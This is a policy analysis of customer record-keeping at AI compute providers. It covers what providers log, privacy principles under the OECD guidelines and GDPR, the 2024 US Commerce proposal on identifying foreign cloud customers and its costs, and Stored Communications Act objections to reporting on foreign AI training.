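# Customer records at AI compute providers: record-keeping duties and data protection for US and non-US users

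## What compute providers record and why governments want it kept

AI compute providers rent out processing power, including the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI models. They routinely record who their customers are, how they pay and how much they use. Governments have begun to make this record-keeping a legal duty. India requires providers to keep customer records for five years, and in January 2024 the United States proposed requiring its cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. Privacy law, by contrast, tends to favour collecting less personal data and deleting it sooner, and European courts have ruled against laws that require logs on everybody. The severity of the conflict depends on the type of record, since keeping a company's name raises a much smaller privacy concern than keeping a month of its engineers' login times.

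### Renting AI computing power

Training a large AI model takes thousands of chips working together, and most developers cannot afford the building, power and cooling to run them, so many rent computing capacity. They usually rent it as infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the provider supplies processing, storage and networking and the customer runs its own choice of software. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) defines IaaS broadly, covering free trials and small virtual servers as well as whole machines. (KYC stands for "know your customer", the banking term for finding out and checking who a client is.) A chatbot subscription would normally fall outside the definition because the subscriber cannot install software on the machine.

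Hyperscale clouds, the giant general-purpose providers, sell most of this capacity. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon Web Services (AWS) held 26 percent of the $168 billion world market for all cloud infrastructure, not just AI, in the third quarter of 2026. Microsoft held 19 percent and Google 16 percent. Specialist providers, called GPU clouds or "neoclouds", concentrate on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do much of the world's AI work. They are far smaller but growing fast. Synergy Research Group's *Neocloud Market Forecast to Approach $400B by 2031* (2026) puts their 2025 revenue above $25 billion, including $9 billion in the last quarter.

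Resellers rent capacity from a provider and rent it on to their own customers. The original provider may know only the reseller, while the reseller has the name and card number of the person using the capacity. A developer that owns its data centre may leave no customer record. For that reason, *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of compute providers as intermediaries for regulators, argues that oversight rules should also count a company's internal use.

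### What one month's rental leaves on file

Suppose a start-up in Ohio and another in Berlin each rent 64 GPUs for 30 days and pay by card. If each has three engineers who make 20 logged actions a day, each account will contain 3 × 20 × 30 = 1,800 timestamped entries. Each rental totals 64 × 24 × 30 = 46,080 GPU-hours.

Heim and colleagues talked to companies and read the privacy policies of six providers, including AWS, Google Cloud and the GPU cloud CoreWeave, to find out what records providers hold. Going by their findings, the file on the Berlin start-up would look roughly like the one below, and the Ohio file would be nearly the same apart from the address.

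| Type of record | What the provider holds on the Berlin start-up | The provider's own use for it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and contact details | Company name and address; names, user names, email addresses and phone numbers of the account holder and engineers; an identity document, if the provider asks for one | Contract, fraud checks |
| Payment data | Card number, billing address, tax identifier, a transaction record for each charge | Billing |
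| Chip use | Type of chip, number of chips (64), start and end times, 46,080 GPU-hours | Billing |
| Access log | 1,800 entries, each with a user name, an internet (IP) address, a date and time, and an action | Security, fixing faults |
| Device details | Type of device, language, time zone, web cookies | Fraud checks, marketing |
| Machine measurements | Power draw, traffic between machines and, at some providers, the load on each chip | Maintenance |

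AWS keeps an access log through a service called CloudTrail, which it switches on when a customer opens an account. Each entry identifies who made a request, from which IP address and when. CloudTrail logs an entry when somebody creates, changes or deletes a resource, for instance by starting a rented machine, according to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history*. It does not usually record commands that an engineer types inside a running machine. Customers can view the past 90 days of entries but cannot alter them, and anyone who wants a longer record has to set one up, according to AWS's *How CloudTrail works*. The 90-day limit applies to what customers can view, so it does not establish how long AWS keeps its own copies.

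The entries contain information about individual people. Each engineer accounts for 600 entries, enough to show roughly when that person starts and stops work, and the IP addresses would often show when they were on a trip or at home for the day.

Compute providers normally cannot see what their customers are running. Heim and colleagues found that providers do not typically retain or inspect a customer's code, training data or model settings, and that they build their systems to prevent it. Google Cloud's privacy notice separates "Service Data", such as account details, charges and authentication records, from the customer's own data. Some providers go further and sell "confidential computing". *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes this as a design that makes it technically impossible for the provider to see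 what the customer is processing.

Machine measurements can still reveal something about the jobs being run. Heim and colleagues cite software that used readings from the machines to tell AI jobs apart across ten model designs with 95 percent accuracy, and other studies that used power draw alone. The researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, in more controlled conditions than those in a commercial data centre. Heim and colleagues add that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high if a false alarm goes to a regulator.

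The records also differ in reliability. A customer can give a false name or disguise an IP address, but chip-hours are very hard to fake because the provider's own equipment counts them. The most reliable records are therefore also the least personal, which makes them more useful to a regulator measuring computing than to a detective trying to find a person.

### Four separate duties

A law can require a provider to collect, verify, retain or report customer records. Collecting means obtaining information from or about the customer, such as a street address entered on a sign-up form. Verifying means checking that information, perhaps against a passport or a company register. Retaining means keeping a record for a set time, even if the business no longer needs it. Reporting means routinely sending records to the government, without waiting for an inquiry into a particular customer.

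The U.S. Department of Commerce separated these duties in its draft, with different clauses for obtaining, checking and keeping customer information and a separate section for reports on AI training. Legislators can adopt one duty without the others, and the choice affects privacy. A duty to collect information may add little to the Berlin start-up's file, because the provider already has most of it. A duty to verify it can add a passport scan, which is more harmful to leak than an email address. A duty to retain it need not add any new data, but it keeps the 1,800 log entries in existence long after the project has ended.

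Blanket retention means that a provider keeps records on all its users, without suspecting any of them. A provider can also preserve a named account's existing records when an official asks. Preservation on request affects far fewer people, but it doesn't help if the provider has already deleted the relevant records.

Reporting is the duty that gives governments data by default, and Heim and colleagues would use it sparingly. They argue that in many cases the provider should keep the records and hand them over only under existing legal powers such as a warrant. They see a stronger case for routine reports when a customer undertakes a large training run. Private companies in other industries already have similar duties. Airlines keep passenger records and check identities, banks must know their account holders, and some governments make telecoms companies store information on their customers'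 activities.

### Why governments want the records

The oldest of the three usual arguments is about hacking in general, not AI in particular. Attackers rent servers, use them to break into other systems, and then abandon them. An investigator may start with little more than an IP address and a time. If the address belongs to a rented server, the provider can match it to an account and to that account's name, payment card and login IP addresses. Under the U.S. Department of Commerce's draft, providers would keep records on accounts in which foreigners have an interest. The department says this is partly to help with law enforcement requests.

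This method needs nearly the whole file. The log must still exist when the request arrives, which is an argument for retention. Verification would also help, because the method works much better if the name is genuine. A careful attacker with a stolen card and a disguised IP address can still defeat it. Because an attack may need only one cheap server, a law with this aim will tend to cover very small customers, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong.

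Export control is a narrower concern. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Egan and Heim pointed out in 2023 that a company barred from buying the chips could still rent them through the cloud. They favoured closer control rather than a blanket ban, which they thought would make American providers lose business and encourage China to build up its own supply. They preferred control partly because a provider can cut off a rental at any time, whereas nobody can recall a chip after export.

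To apply a rule of that kind, a provider has to know who the customer is and who owns or controls it, since a barred company could rent through a subsidiary. Governments therefore want records of beneficial owners, whom the Commerce draft defines as individuals who exercise substantial control over a customer or own at least 25 percent of it. If one shareholder held 30 percent of the Berlin start-up, that person's name would matter more for this purpose than most of the engineers' log entries, which would mainly hint at where the users are.

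The newest argument concerns the training of very powerful AI models. Egan and Heim, who proposed checks only on customers above a high threshold of computing, start from the fact that providers bill for chips by the hour. A provider can therefore estimate a customer's total computing without reading any of the customer's data:

operations ≤ chip-hours × 3,600 × maximum operations per second per chip

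If each GPU can perform at most 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, either start-up's 46,080 GPU-hours amount to at most about 1.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. This limit applies however many jobs the customer ran, so, as Heim and colleagues observe, it also limits the size of any single training run on those chips. They expected the largest runs in 2024 to use tens of thousands of chips, hundreds of times more than either start-up rents.

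For this purpose, providers have little reason to keep a detailed file on the Ohio or Berlin engineers, because chip-hours would be enough to rule both companies out. The approach has gaps, which its proponents admit. A developer could split a large job among several providers so that none of them sees the total. Egan and Heim also concede that some smaller models, which don't need much computing, already raise concerns about biological and chemical weapons. They advise against lowering the threshold far enough to catch those models, because it would also cover a great many ordinary customers.

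These arguments often appear together in policy documents, but they support keeping different records. The case for counting chip-hours does not establish that a provider should store every login, and a law that cites all three aims still has to justify each record separately.

### The privacy principles

Two texts supply the principles for judging such laws. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members include the United States and Germany, adopted its *Guidelines Governing the Protection of Privacy and Transborder Flows of Personal Data* in 1980 and revised them in 2013. The guidelines are a political commitment and are not legally binding. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, is binding, and Article 5 contains its core principles.

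Both protect individuals, so whether they apply depends largely on what counts as personal data. Heim and colleagues are somewhat reassured because the customers who matter for advanced AI are mostly companies, and the GDPR typically puts fewer constraints on data about companies. This argument is persuasive for records of chip-hours but much less so for access logs. The GDPR's definition covers any information relating to an identifiable person and explicitly mentions online identifiers, and each of the Berlin start-up's 1,800 log entries points to one of three people. The EU is negotiating changes to the regulation, but its member states agreed in October 2026 to defend the existing definition, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

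The GDPR's data minimisation principle requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. The OECD text likewise calls for limits on collection and for data relevant to its use. A provider needs a card number to charge a card, but it is less clear whether it needs an engineer's date of birth. If a law requires the provider to collect the date of birth, the test becomes whether the data is necessary for the government's aim rather than for the business.

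Under the principle of purpose limitation, a company must say why it is collecting personal data and may not then use it for an incompatible purpose. Access logs that a provider keeps to spot intruders serve a different purpose if police can search them years later. The OECD guidelines allow other uses with the person's consent or "by the authority of law", and a record-keeping mandate would ordinarily rely on legal authority. The GDPR has its own rules on when a legal obligation justifies processing personal data and on sending it abroad.

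The GDPR's storage limitation principle lets a company keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires, with some allowance for archives, research and statistics. A retention mandate is most at odds with this principle, because it is meant to keep records that the provider might otherwise delete. The OECD guidelines contain no separate time limit, so the GDPR is stricter on this point.

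Both texts require reasonable or appropriate protection against loss and unauthorised access. Longer retention makes this harder because records can be stolen for as long as the provider keeps them. A theft does more harm if the provider also keeps copies of the documents it used to check customers' identities.

The OECD guidelines allow exceptions, including for national security, but say that governments should keep them "as few as possible" and tell the public about them. The GDPR also lets a company process personal data to comply with a legal obligation, if the EU or national law that imposes the obligation serves a public interest and is proportionate to its aim.

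## The 2024 US proposal to identify foreign cloud customers

On 29 January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud companies identify their foreign customers, verify the information they collect and keep the evidence for at least two years after an account falls out of use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would add these rules to the department's regulations as a new subpart (15 CFR Part 7, subpart D). Commerce had not finalized the proposal as of May 2026, but the text is detailed enough to work out what would happen to the files on the Ohio and Berlin start-ups.

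### Two executive orders

The proposal goes back to Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021. The order directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American providers to verify the identity of foreigners who open or hold IaaS accounts. It also allowed the department to bar or restrict accounts from a particular country or person if it had reasonable grounds to link either to hacking. President Biden's order on AI, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, called for providers to make their foreign resellers run the same checks and to report foreigners who train large AI models on rented machines. The reporting duty raises separate questions under US privacy law. Both orders rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives a president wide power over transactions with foreigners during a declared national emergency.

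The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency that drafted the rule, justified it by saying that foreign hackers switch quickly between rented servers as they spy or steal trade secrets. Some rent through foreign resellers, which may keep no record of who their customers are, so a subpoena may not identify them. The bureau added that frequent switching makes it harder to identify victims and help them defend their networks.

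Commerce received 21 comments on a preliminary notice that it published in September 2021, and by the bureau's account many of them favoured retention duties across a broad range of cloud services. Commenters generally backed checks on all new customers, not only foreign ones. Many also hoped the rule would help American police obtain domain-name registry records, which had become harder to get since the GDPR. Most worried about the cost, and some thought hackers would evade the checks. In its summary, the bureau did not say how many commenters held each view.

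### Which companies and services it covers

The draft counts a service as IaaS if the customer can run software "that is not predefined" on the provider's machines. GPU rental clearly meets this test.

The bureau's commentary would extend the term further, to content delivery networks, which store copies of web pages close to their readers; proxy services, which relay traffic; and domain name resolution, which turns a web address into a server's numerical one. It would exclude companies that only register domain names. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group for cloud providers, data centres, web hosts and domain registrars, objected that customers of these extra services cannot install software. That seems right, and it means the commentary conflicts with the definition.

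The coalition also feared that the rule would cover blogs and online photo storage. That is a strained reading of the rule, but the coalition could point to the Motion Picture Association, which had argued that web hosting and domain registration are both covered. The coalition suggested limiting the definition of "software" to programs that can execute code capable of harming other systems. This change would not affect either start-up, since both run their own code on rented machines.

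The duties apply to any US person that offers IaaS, including American resellers. The definition excludes foreign subsidiaries of American companies, as several commenters had asked. If the Berlin start-up signed its contract with a provider's German subsidiary, that subsidiary would not count as a US provider. The draft does not settle whether the subsidiary would still count as a foreign reseller of its parent's capacity, in which case the same checks would apply.

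### What goes in the file

A provider would have to collect a minimum set of details from each foreign customer and each foreign beneficial owner. Suppose again that one shareholder who lives in Berlin and is not a US citizen owns 30 percent of the Berlin start-up.

| Item | The Berlin start-up | Its 30 percent shareholder |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Business name and any other name it trades under; the country whose law it is organised under; the names of its beneficial owners | Full legal name |
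| Address | Principal place of business, and where it will use the service | Home or business street address, and where the shareholder will use the service |
| Payment | Card number, account number, customer or transaction identifier, cryptocurrency wallet address, or the equivalent for any other method | The same details for the same account |
| Email | Contact address | Contact address |
| Telephone | Contact number | Contact number |
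| IP addresses | Those used to reach or administer the account, with the date and time of each action | Any that the shareholder uses |

The items in the middle column add little to the records providers already keep, although commenters had told the bureau that providers normally collect an email address and a payment method but no uniform set of data beyond that. The main additions are in the right-hand column. A shareholder who never logs in would have to give a street address and telephone number to a company they have no contract with.

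The clause on IP addresses is hard to apply. It covers logins "related to ongoing verification" of the foreign person's ownership or control of the account. On a narrow reading, the provider could keep an occasional sample to confirm that the same people still own or control the account. On a broad reading, it would keep all 1,800 of the Berlin start-up's log entries. A cautious provider would probably keep them all, because the bureau's commentary lists IP addresses without limiting them to verification. The clause also appears in a list of things to obtain before opening the account, when no log of its use can exist.

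The bureau dropped national identification numbers from the required records after public feedback, because it thought checking them would be unduly burdensome and unnecessary. The file also need not record how many chips the customer rented or for how long, so this part of the rule would not help a regulator find large training runs.

### Checking identities and keeping the evidence

Each provider would write its own Customer Identification Program, suited to its size, its products and their risks. The provider would need a "reasonable belief" that it knows who each customer is. To verify identity, it could examine documents, use other methods such as comparing the customer's details with a company register, or do both. If it could not verify a company's identity, it would have to ask for more information about the individuals behind the company.

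The programme would also have to specify when to refuse or close an account after a failed check, and what to offer a legitimate customer who fails the check or whose stolen identity someone else has used. The draft is inconsistent about timing. It requires verification before an account opens, but it also requires terms on which an unverified customer may use the account, such as restricted permissions or closer monitoring. The bureau asked for comments on whether to allow such early access. After verification, the provider would re-check its information periodically, and customers would have to report new beneficial owners.

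The provider would then keep everything it had collected, the methods and results of its checks, an explanation of how it resolved any discrepancy, and "a copy or description" of each document it relied on. Because a description is enough, a provider could take the less intrusive option of recording that it had seen a valid German passport on a certain date, without storing the scan. The draft does not encourage providers to choose this option.

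The provider would have to keep these records for at least two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it, so the total time would depend on how long the customer used the account. If the Berlin start-up opened an account in January 2027 and closed it in January 2032, the provider would hold its sign-up details for at least seven years, until January 2034. The proposal sets no date by which the provider must delete the records. The bureau described the two-year period as a preliminary judgement of what law enforcement would need if an account came under suspicion. It asked about alternatives but cited no figures on how long such investigations take.

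The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), a digital rights non-profit, supported the aim of stopping foreign hackers but thought this requirement disproportionate because it applies to every foreign customer, whatever the risk. CDT asked Commerce to require providers to collect less data and keep it for a shorter time. It also pointed out that the requirement conflicts with European rules on data minimisation, and warned that the stored files would attract attackers.

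The proposal would require providers to use methods such as encryption to keep customer records from outsiders and from employees with no need to see them. Providers could still share the records wherever doing so was consistent with the rule or otherwise "lawful", so the limits on sharing would forbid few disclosures that the law now allows. Providers could also exchange threat information with one another.

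### Resellers, annual certificates and the way out

Under the draft, an American reseller would count as a provider and need its own programme, though it could adopt its supplier's. An American provider could do business only with foreign resellers that run a compliant programme, and it would have to give Commerce a copy of a reseller's programme within ten days of a request. If there were evidence that a reseller had no working programme or was making no good-faith effort to stop abuse, the provider would have to take steps to close the reseller's account. It would have to end the relationship within 30 days if it knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem.

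The Internet Infrastructure Coalition worried that resellers would have to give their customer lists, a valuable asset, to their suppliers. The proposed identity programme mostly would not require this. The supplier would collect the reseller's written procedures and some totals, and the reseller would keep the customers' names. That is better for the reseller's business and for privacy, but it somewhat weakens the case for the rule. An American investigator would still have to get the name from a company abroad, although the company would have it on record.

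Once a year, each provider would certify to Commerce that it had reviewed and updated its programme. On the form, it would describe how it verifies identity and detects malicious activity. It would also list its foreign resellers and give the number of foreign accounts it had failed to verify. It would report how many customers it has, but would not send Commerce a list of them. For each unverified customer, it would give the date the account opened, a plan for completing the check and the date it would close the account if the check failed.

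A civil fine could reach $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Wilful violations could bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

A provider could be exempted from the identity programme and the annual certificates by running an "Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program", but it would still have to file the AI-training reports. Under the program, the provider would list warning signs such as unusual account activity, monitor for them, and respond by contacting the customer, suspending the account or calling the police. The Secretary of Commerce would decide on each application after consulting the defence, justice, homeland security and intelligence chiefs. Voluntary cooperation with investigators would count in the provider's favour, as would joining an industry consortium for privacy-preserving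 analysis of shared data. The secretary could revoke the exemption at any time.

Under an exemption, the Berlin shareholder might never have to show a passport, but the provider would monitor the engineers' behaviour more closely. The bureau also asked whether keeping better event logs should be one of the practices that qualify a provider for an exemption. If so, the provider might keep login records for as long as before.

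The coalition complained that the draft sets no deadline for deciding on an exemption and no procedure for appealing if one is revoked. This is a fair criticism, because a company would have to invest in the programme before knowing whether it would be exempt from the identity checks. The coalition's argument that the exemption requires providers to collect identity data anyway is less convincing, because the draft mentions suspicious identity details only as an example of a warning sign.

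### How a rule about foreigners reaches Americans

The duty to keep records applies only to accounts with a foreign customer or beneficial owner. If a provider determines that a customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons, the customer-identification rules no longer apply to the account. But the provider must ask every customer to determine this, and it must use "reasonable due diligence" to check any claim to be a US person, so having customers tick a box may not be enough.

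The bureau's commentary and its proposed text differ on how far this goes. Under the commentary, every new customer would supply the minimum details, but Americans would not need to be verified. The proposed text requires those details only from foreigners, but it exempts an American account only after the provider "verifies" the owners' status by documents or other methods. Either way, the Ohio start-up would go through some kind of check.

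The Ohio company could easily prove its own status, since a company organised under American law is a US person and a state register will confirm it. Its owners' status would be harder to prove. The definition covers citizens, lawful permanent residents and "any person located in the United States", so a German founder who owned 30 percent of the company and lived in Ohio on a work visa would be a US person. If that founder moved back to Berlin, the company would have a foreign beneficial owner and its account would come under the rule. An American citizen could make the same move without affecting the account's status.

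CDT pointed out that a driving licence does not prove citizenship or permanent residence, because foreigners visiting the United States can obtain one. Only a US passport, a green card and possibly a birth certificate prove either. CDT argued that the rule would therefore in effect lead providers to demand some of the most sensitive papers that people own. This argument is too strong, because CDT's summary of the definition leaves out the part about location. The German founder in Ohio needs to show only presence in the country. A local licence is weak evidence of that, since it shows where a person lived on the day of issue, not where the person using the account is now.

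CDT expected many providers to keep copies of Americans' passports and green cards, because an auditor might later ask how they had decided a person's status and the fines for mistakes are high. Journalists, dissidents and business people who travel abroad would be particularly exposed. CDT asked Commerce to specify which evidence is acceptable and to require providers to destroy the documents promptly after confirming a person's status. The Bureau of Industry and Security had asked for comments on a similar idea, whether to require secure deletion for accounts that belong exclusively to US persons. Requiring deletion looks inexpensive, since a dated note of the result would satisfy an auditor if the final rule said so.

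The Internet Infrastructure Coalition wanted a lighter test, with mass-market services exempt entirely. Other providers could treat a customer as American based on a US IP address at sign-up, a US billing address or the customer's own declaration. Most Americans would then never have to show a document, but neither would most hackers. The coalition notes in the same comment that malicious users can easily disguise their location. Any test that is easy for honest Americans to pass is also easy for a foreigner posing as one. I see no obvious way around this, and neither side offered one.

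The coalition also argued that checking American customers of American companies exceeds the emergency powers behind the rule, which cover property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Commerce could reply that a provider cannot identify foreign customers without checking everyone, but no court has tested the argument because there is no final rule.

### What a check would cost

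The bureau put the cost of identifying, verifying and recording one customer at $39. The sum is simple:

20 minutes × $118 an hour ≈ $39

The hourly figure is an operations manager's average wage, doubled to cover benefits and overheads. Including the other duties, the bureau estimated the total cost at between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The high estimate is more than 600 times the low one, mainly because the bureau did not know how many companies resell cloud services. For the low estimate, it assumed 25 core providers with 100 new accounts each per year. For the high estimate, it added all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers and assumed 1,000 new accounts per year for every company.

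Against this the Internet Infrastructure Coalition cited a 2022 survey of global banks by Fenergo, which sells compliance software. The banks reported spending $500 to $4,500 on each "know your customer" review and taking 31 to 210 days over it. That is about 13 to 115 times the bureau's cost per check. Applied to the bureau's own upper estimate of accounts, even the cheapest bank review gives a startling total:

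1,837 companies × 1,000 accounts × $500 ≈ $919 million a year

The comparison is unfair as it stands. The days cover the whole review, including any wait for documents, while the 20 minutes are staff time. Only the dollar figures measure the same thing. Banks also have to look for money laundering, which can mean asking where a client's wealth came from and what payments to expect, and the draft does not require such checks.

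These reviews seem to have been unusually demanding, judging by the survey's other figures. Nearly all the banks had 500 to 3,000 full-time staff on this work, and most completed 2,000 to 4,000 reviews a month, or at most eight per employee a month. That pace would probably be too slow for opening ordinary personal accounts. The coalition does not specify the type of client, but the figures fit large companies with complicated ownership much better than a student with a credit card.

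Both sides use the banking comparison selectively. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use* reports that the bureau's press release cited similar requirements in other industries as a precedent. The bureau's cost estimate, however, is far below what banks report. The coalition relies on bank costs but elsewhere in its comment doubts that bank rules are a useful model for the cloud.

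Its stronger criticism is that the bureau left out some costs. The bureau's tables include the time of operations managers and lawyers, but not engineers' time, fees to identity-checking companies or a separate cost for secure storage. The bureau allowed 80 hours, or $9,440, to develop a programme. One of the coalition's members estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million. Spread over ten years at 1,000 new accounts a year, $1 million adds $100 to each check, on top of the cost of reviewing documents.

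The assumed maximum of 1,000 new accounts a year also looks low, at least for the largest providers, such as AWS, because free trials count. The realistic cost of verifying a single person with a card and a passport may not be far above $39. It would be higher for the Berlin start-up, which has a shareholder to trace and verify. For a small provider, the set-up cost could matter more than the cost of verifying either customer.

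### Whether the checks would reduce abuse

Commerce did not estimate the proposal's benefits in money. Its Bureau of Industry and Security said that it lacked the data to compare them with the costs, and that nobody can say exactly how many attacks have used American cloud services because skilled attackers hide their tracks. It argued instead that much of the economy depends on these services and that serious disruption would be very expensive. That is a reason to worry about attacks, but it does not establish that identity checks would prevent them.

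In a September 2023 report, which the Internet Infrastructure Coalition quotes at length, the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC) concluded that the checks described in Order 13984 "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse by foreign hackers. NSTAC's members come from the telecommunications and technology industries. Most attackers route their activity through at least one intermediary, and some take over legitimate customers' accounts. Others could move to uncooperative hosts abroad. NSTAC also expected the checks to expand the market for stolen identities and cause friction with allies. It recommended developing a framework of good practice against abuse before considering identity checks.

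The committee was judging a scheme that included national identification information. Commerce removed that information four months later, which partly addresses the privacy objection. The change does little to resolve the committee's doubts about effectiveness, because requiring less information does not make the check harder to pass for a hacker who can buy a stolen identity.

NSTAC's evidence was also thin. The committee said nobody had briefed it on any rigorous study of ways to tell malicious domestic users from malicious foreign ones. Its conclusion is therefore the expert judgement of industries that would bear much of the cost. The lack of studies weakens Commerce's case more than its critics', because Commerce was proposing a new duty.

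A check that deters nobody may still help investigators afterwards, which is another of the draft's aims. An attacker who signs up with a stolen name still has to pay and log in, and either record could connect one attack to another. If hackers left for hosts abroad, Commerce might count that as a partial success, since it wants to keep them off American services. These benefits are plausible, but they come mainly from payment details and access logs, which many providers already hold, and they give much less reason to collect passports.

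The coalition preferred that the money be spent on detection. Providers already use automated tools that compare an account's activity with its past behaviour, and the coalition feared that paperwork would take staff away from this work. It also thought that intrusive checks would drive honest customers to foreign competitors and do the most harm to people under repressive governments who rely on American services for privacy. It offered no measurements of its own to support these claims.

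### Where the proposal stands

President Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. Order 13984, which he issued himself, remains in force. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026) extended the underlying emergency, which dates from 2015, for another year from 1 April 2026. The notice records that Order 14110 was revoked, but lists Order 13984 among the measures taken under the emergency with no mention of revocation.

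In May 2026, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a public database of AI laws and policies, still described the rule as proposed and not enacted. Until it is enacted, the rule binds nobody. Order 13984 required Commerce to propose regulations and invite comment. Commerce has arguably done that, so the rule could remain a proposal indefinitely.

If Commerce finished the rule, its core would still have a legal basis, because the identity checks on foreign customers, the two-year retention period and the exemption all come from Order 13984. The AI-training reports and the specific duties concerning foreign resellers came from Order 14110, and the department would have to drop them or justify them under another authority. Providers would probably have up to a year to comply with the finished rule. Meanwhile, Commerce has turned to export controls for a narrower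 purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires overseas data centres, among others, to investigate who owns their customers.

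## US privacy law and the proposed reports on foreign AI training

Most of the 2024 proposal would leave customer records with the provider until an investigator asked for them. Section 7.308, however, would require a provider to report a foreign customer to the Commerce Department within 15 days of learning that the customer was renting its machines to train a certain kind of large AI model. Critics argued that the Stored Communications Act of 1986 forbids such reports, and they appear to be right for most large providers. The Act also protects foreign customers on the same terms as Americans, which is unusual in US privacy law.

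### What would trigger a report

Under the text AGORA reproduces, a provider would have to report when it had "knowledge" of a transaction by or on behalf of a foreigner that led or might lead to the training of a large AI model. The duty would apply only to models with "potential capabilities" that "could be used" for malicious cyber activity. The draft uses the definition of "knowledge" in the export-control regulations, which includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a provider could not escape the duty by ignoring obvious signs.

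The draft gives four examples. In the simplest, a foreign company signs a contract with an American provider to train a qualifying model. An American company that invests in a foreign one and pays partly in credits for its own cloud would also have to report if it had reason to believe the recipient would use the credits to train such a model. In another example, a job becomes reportable partway through because changes to the training make the model more capable than either side expected. In the last, the training runs on machines in someone else's building, and the company that agreed to do the training would have to report it.

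The definition of the model is harder to apply. It covers any model that could help with cyberattacks and has the technical features of a "dual-use foundation model" or other, unspecified "technical parameters of concern". A dual-use foundation model is, roughly, a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that is good at dangerous tasks or could easily become so. The listed ways of helping an attacker range from finding software flaws to spreading disinformation. Commerce would set the exact technical conditions later in interpretive rules, but it had issued none when the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) commented in April 2024.

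CDT objected that the word "could" made the definition too broad. Coding assistants were already widely available, and they can also help find and exploit flaws. Because the definition's list of malicious uses includes disinformation, it would also cover models that only generate text or images. CDT could not tell which large models would fall outside the definition, so a provider might have to report any foreigner who rented enough computing power to train a large model.

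The Berlin start-up shows how far the wording might reach. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 20 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens would therefore need:

6 × (20 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (500 × 10<sup>9</sup>) = 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations

The start-up's 64 GPUs could perform at most about 1.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations in 30 days, so it could train a model of that size. It might not have to train one from scratch, because the draft defines training as any process by which a model learns from data, which would include adapting a model that someone else has published.

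Until Commerce set its own conditions, Order 14110 limited reporting to models that needed more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, about 600 times the Berlin start-up's maximum. The proposed rule has no such threshold. CDT's criticism is therefore fair, but Commerce could have addressed much of it by adding one. BSA, a software industry group, asked for clear definitions and thresholds in the reporting duty.

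### What the report would contain

The first half of the report would identify the foreign customer. It would include the names, addresses, contact details and payment identifiers that the proposal's identification rules already require, and the login IP addresses and times connected with verifying who controls the account. It would also name the "ultimate" beneficial owner and the place the training request came from.

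The second half would give the estimated number of operations in the training run, its start and completion dates, and information on training practices, including the main type of AI chip. It would also cover how the trained model's parameters are protected, and any security incident in the previous four years that gave someone unauthorised access to them or to the model's source code. Commerce could then ask for more information on anything that raised a national security concern, and the provider would have another 15 days to answer.

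The Berlin start-up's provider could fill in most of the report's first half from its files. It could also supply the chip type and rental dates, and estimate the number of operations from its billing records, but it would have to ask the customer about past break-ins. The US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that do business with China, thought customers were extremely unlikely to hand over such confidential information for a report to the US government.

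Providers would also have to tell Commerce each year which tools they use to detect relevant training runs. This would put pressure on them to look more closely at customers' work, which they have deliberately made hard for themselves to see, although the draft does not require them to inspect a customer's code or data.

A foreign reseller would send its report to its American supplier within 15 days, and the supplier would have to pass it to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. If the reseller failed to comply and did not correct the problem, the supplier would have to suspend service to the reseller.

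### The conflict with the Stored Communications Act

Salgado and Litt (2024), in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*, set out the legal objection. Richard Salgado had run Google's law enforcement and information security work, and Robert Litt had been the top lawyer in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. CDT made the same argument six days later and cited their article for its final step. The argument goes as follows:

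1. The Act covers any "remote computing service", which the U.S. Code's *18 USC 2711* defines as providing the public with "computer storage or processing services" over an electronic communications system. The proposal defines IaaS as a service that provides "processing, storage, networks, or other fundamental computing resources". A company that rents GPUs to the public fits both definitions.
2. Section 2702 of the U.S. Code forbids such a company to knowingly give a customer's records to a "governmental entity", a term that includes every federal department. The names, payment details and login records in a Commerce report are customer records.
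3. The ban has exceptions, including legal process such as a subpoena, the customer's consent, and emergencies involving a danger of death or serious physical injury. A routine report on a customer whom nobody suspects of a crime does not fit any of them.
4. The proposal relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a general law from 1977. Neither a regulation nor an executive order can override a statute, and when two statutes conflict, courts ordinarily prefer the specific, later one. Congress could have added an exception for presidentially declared emergencies to the Stored Communications Act, but did not.

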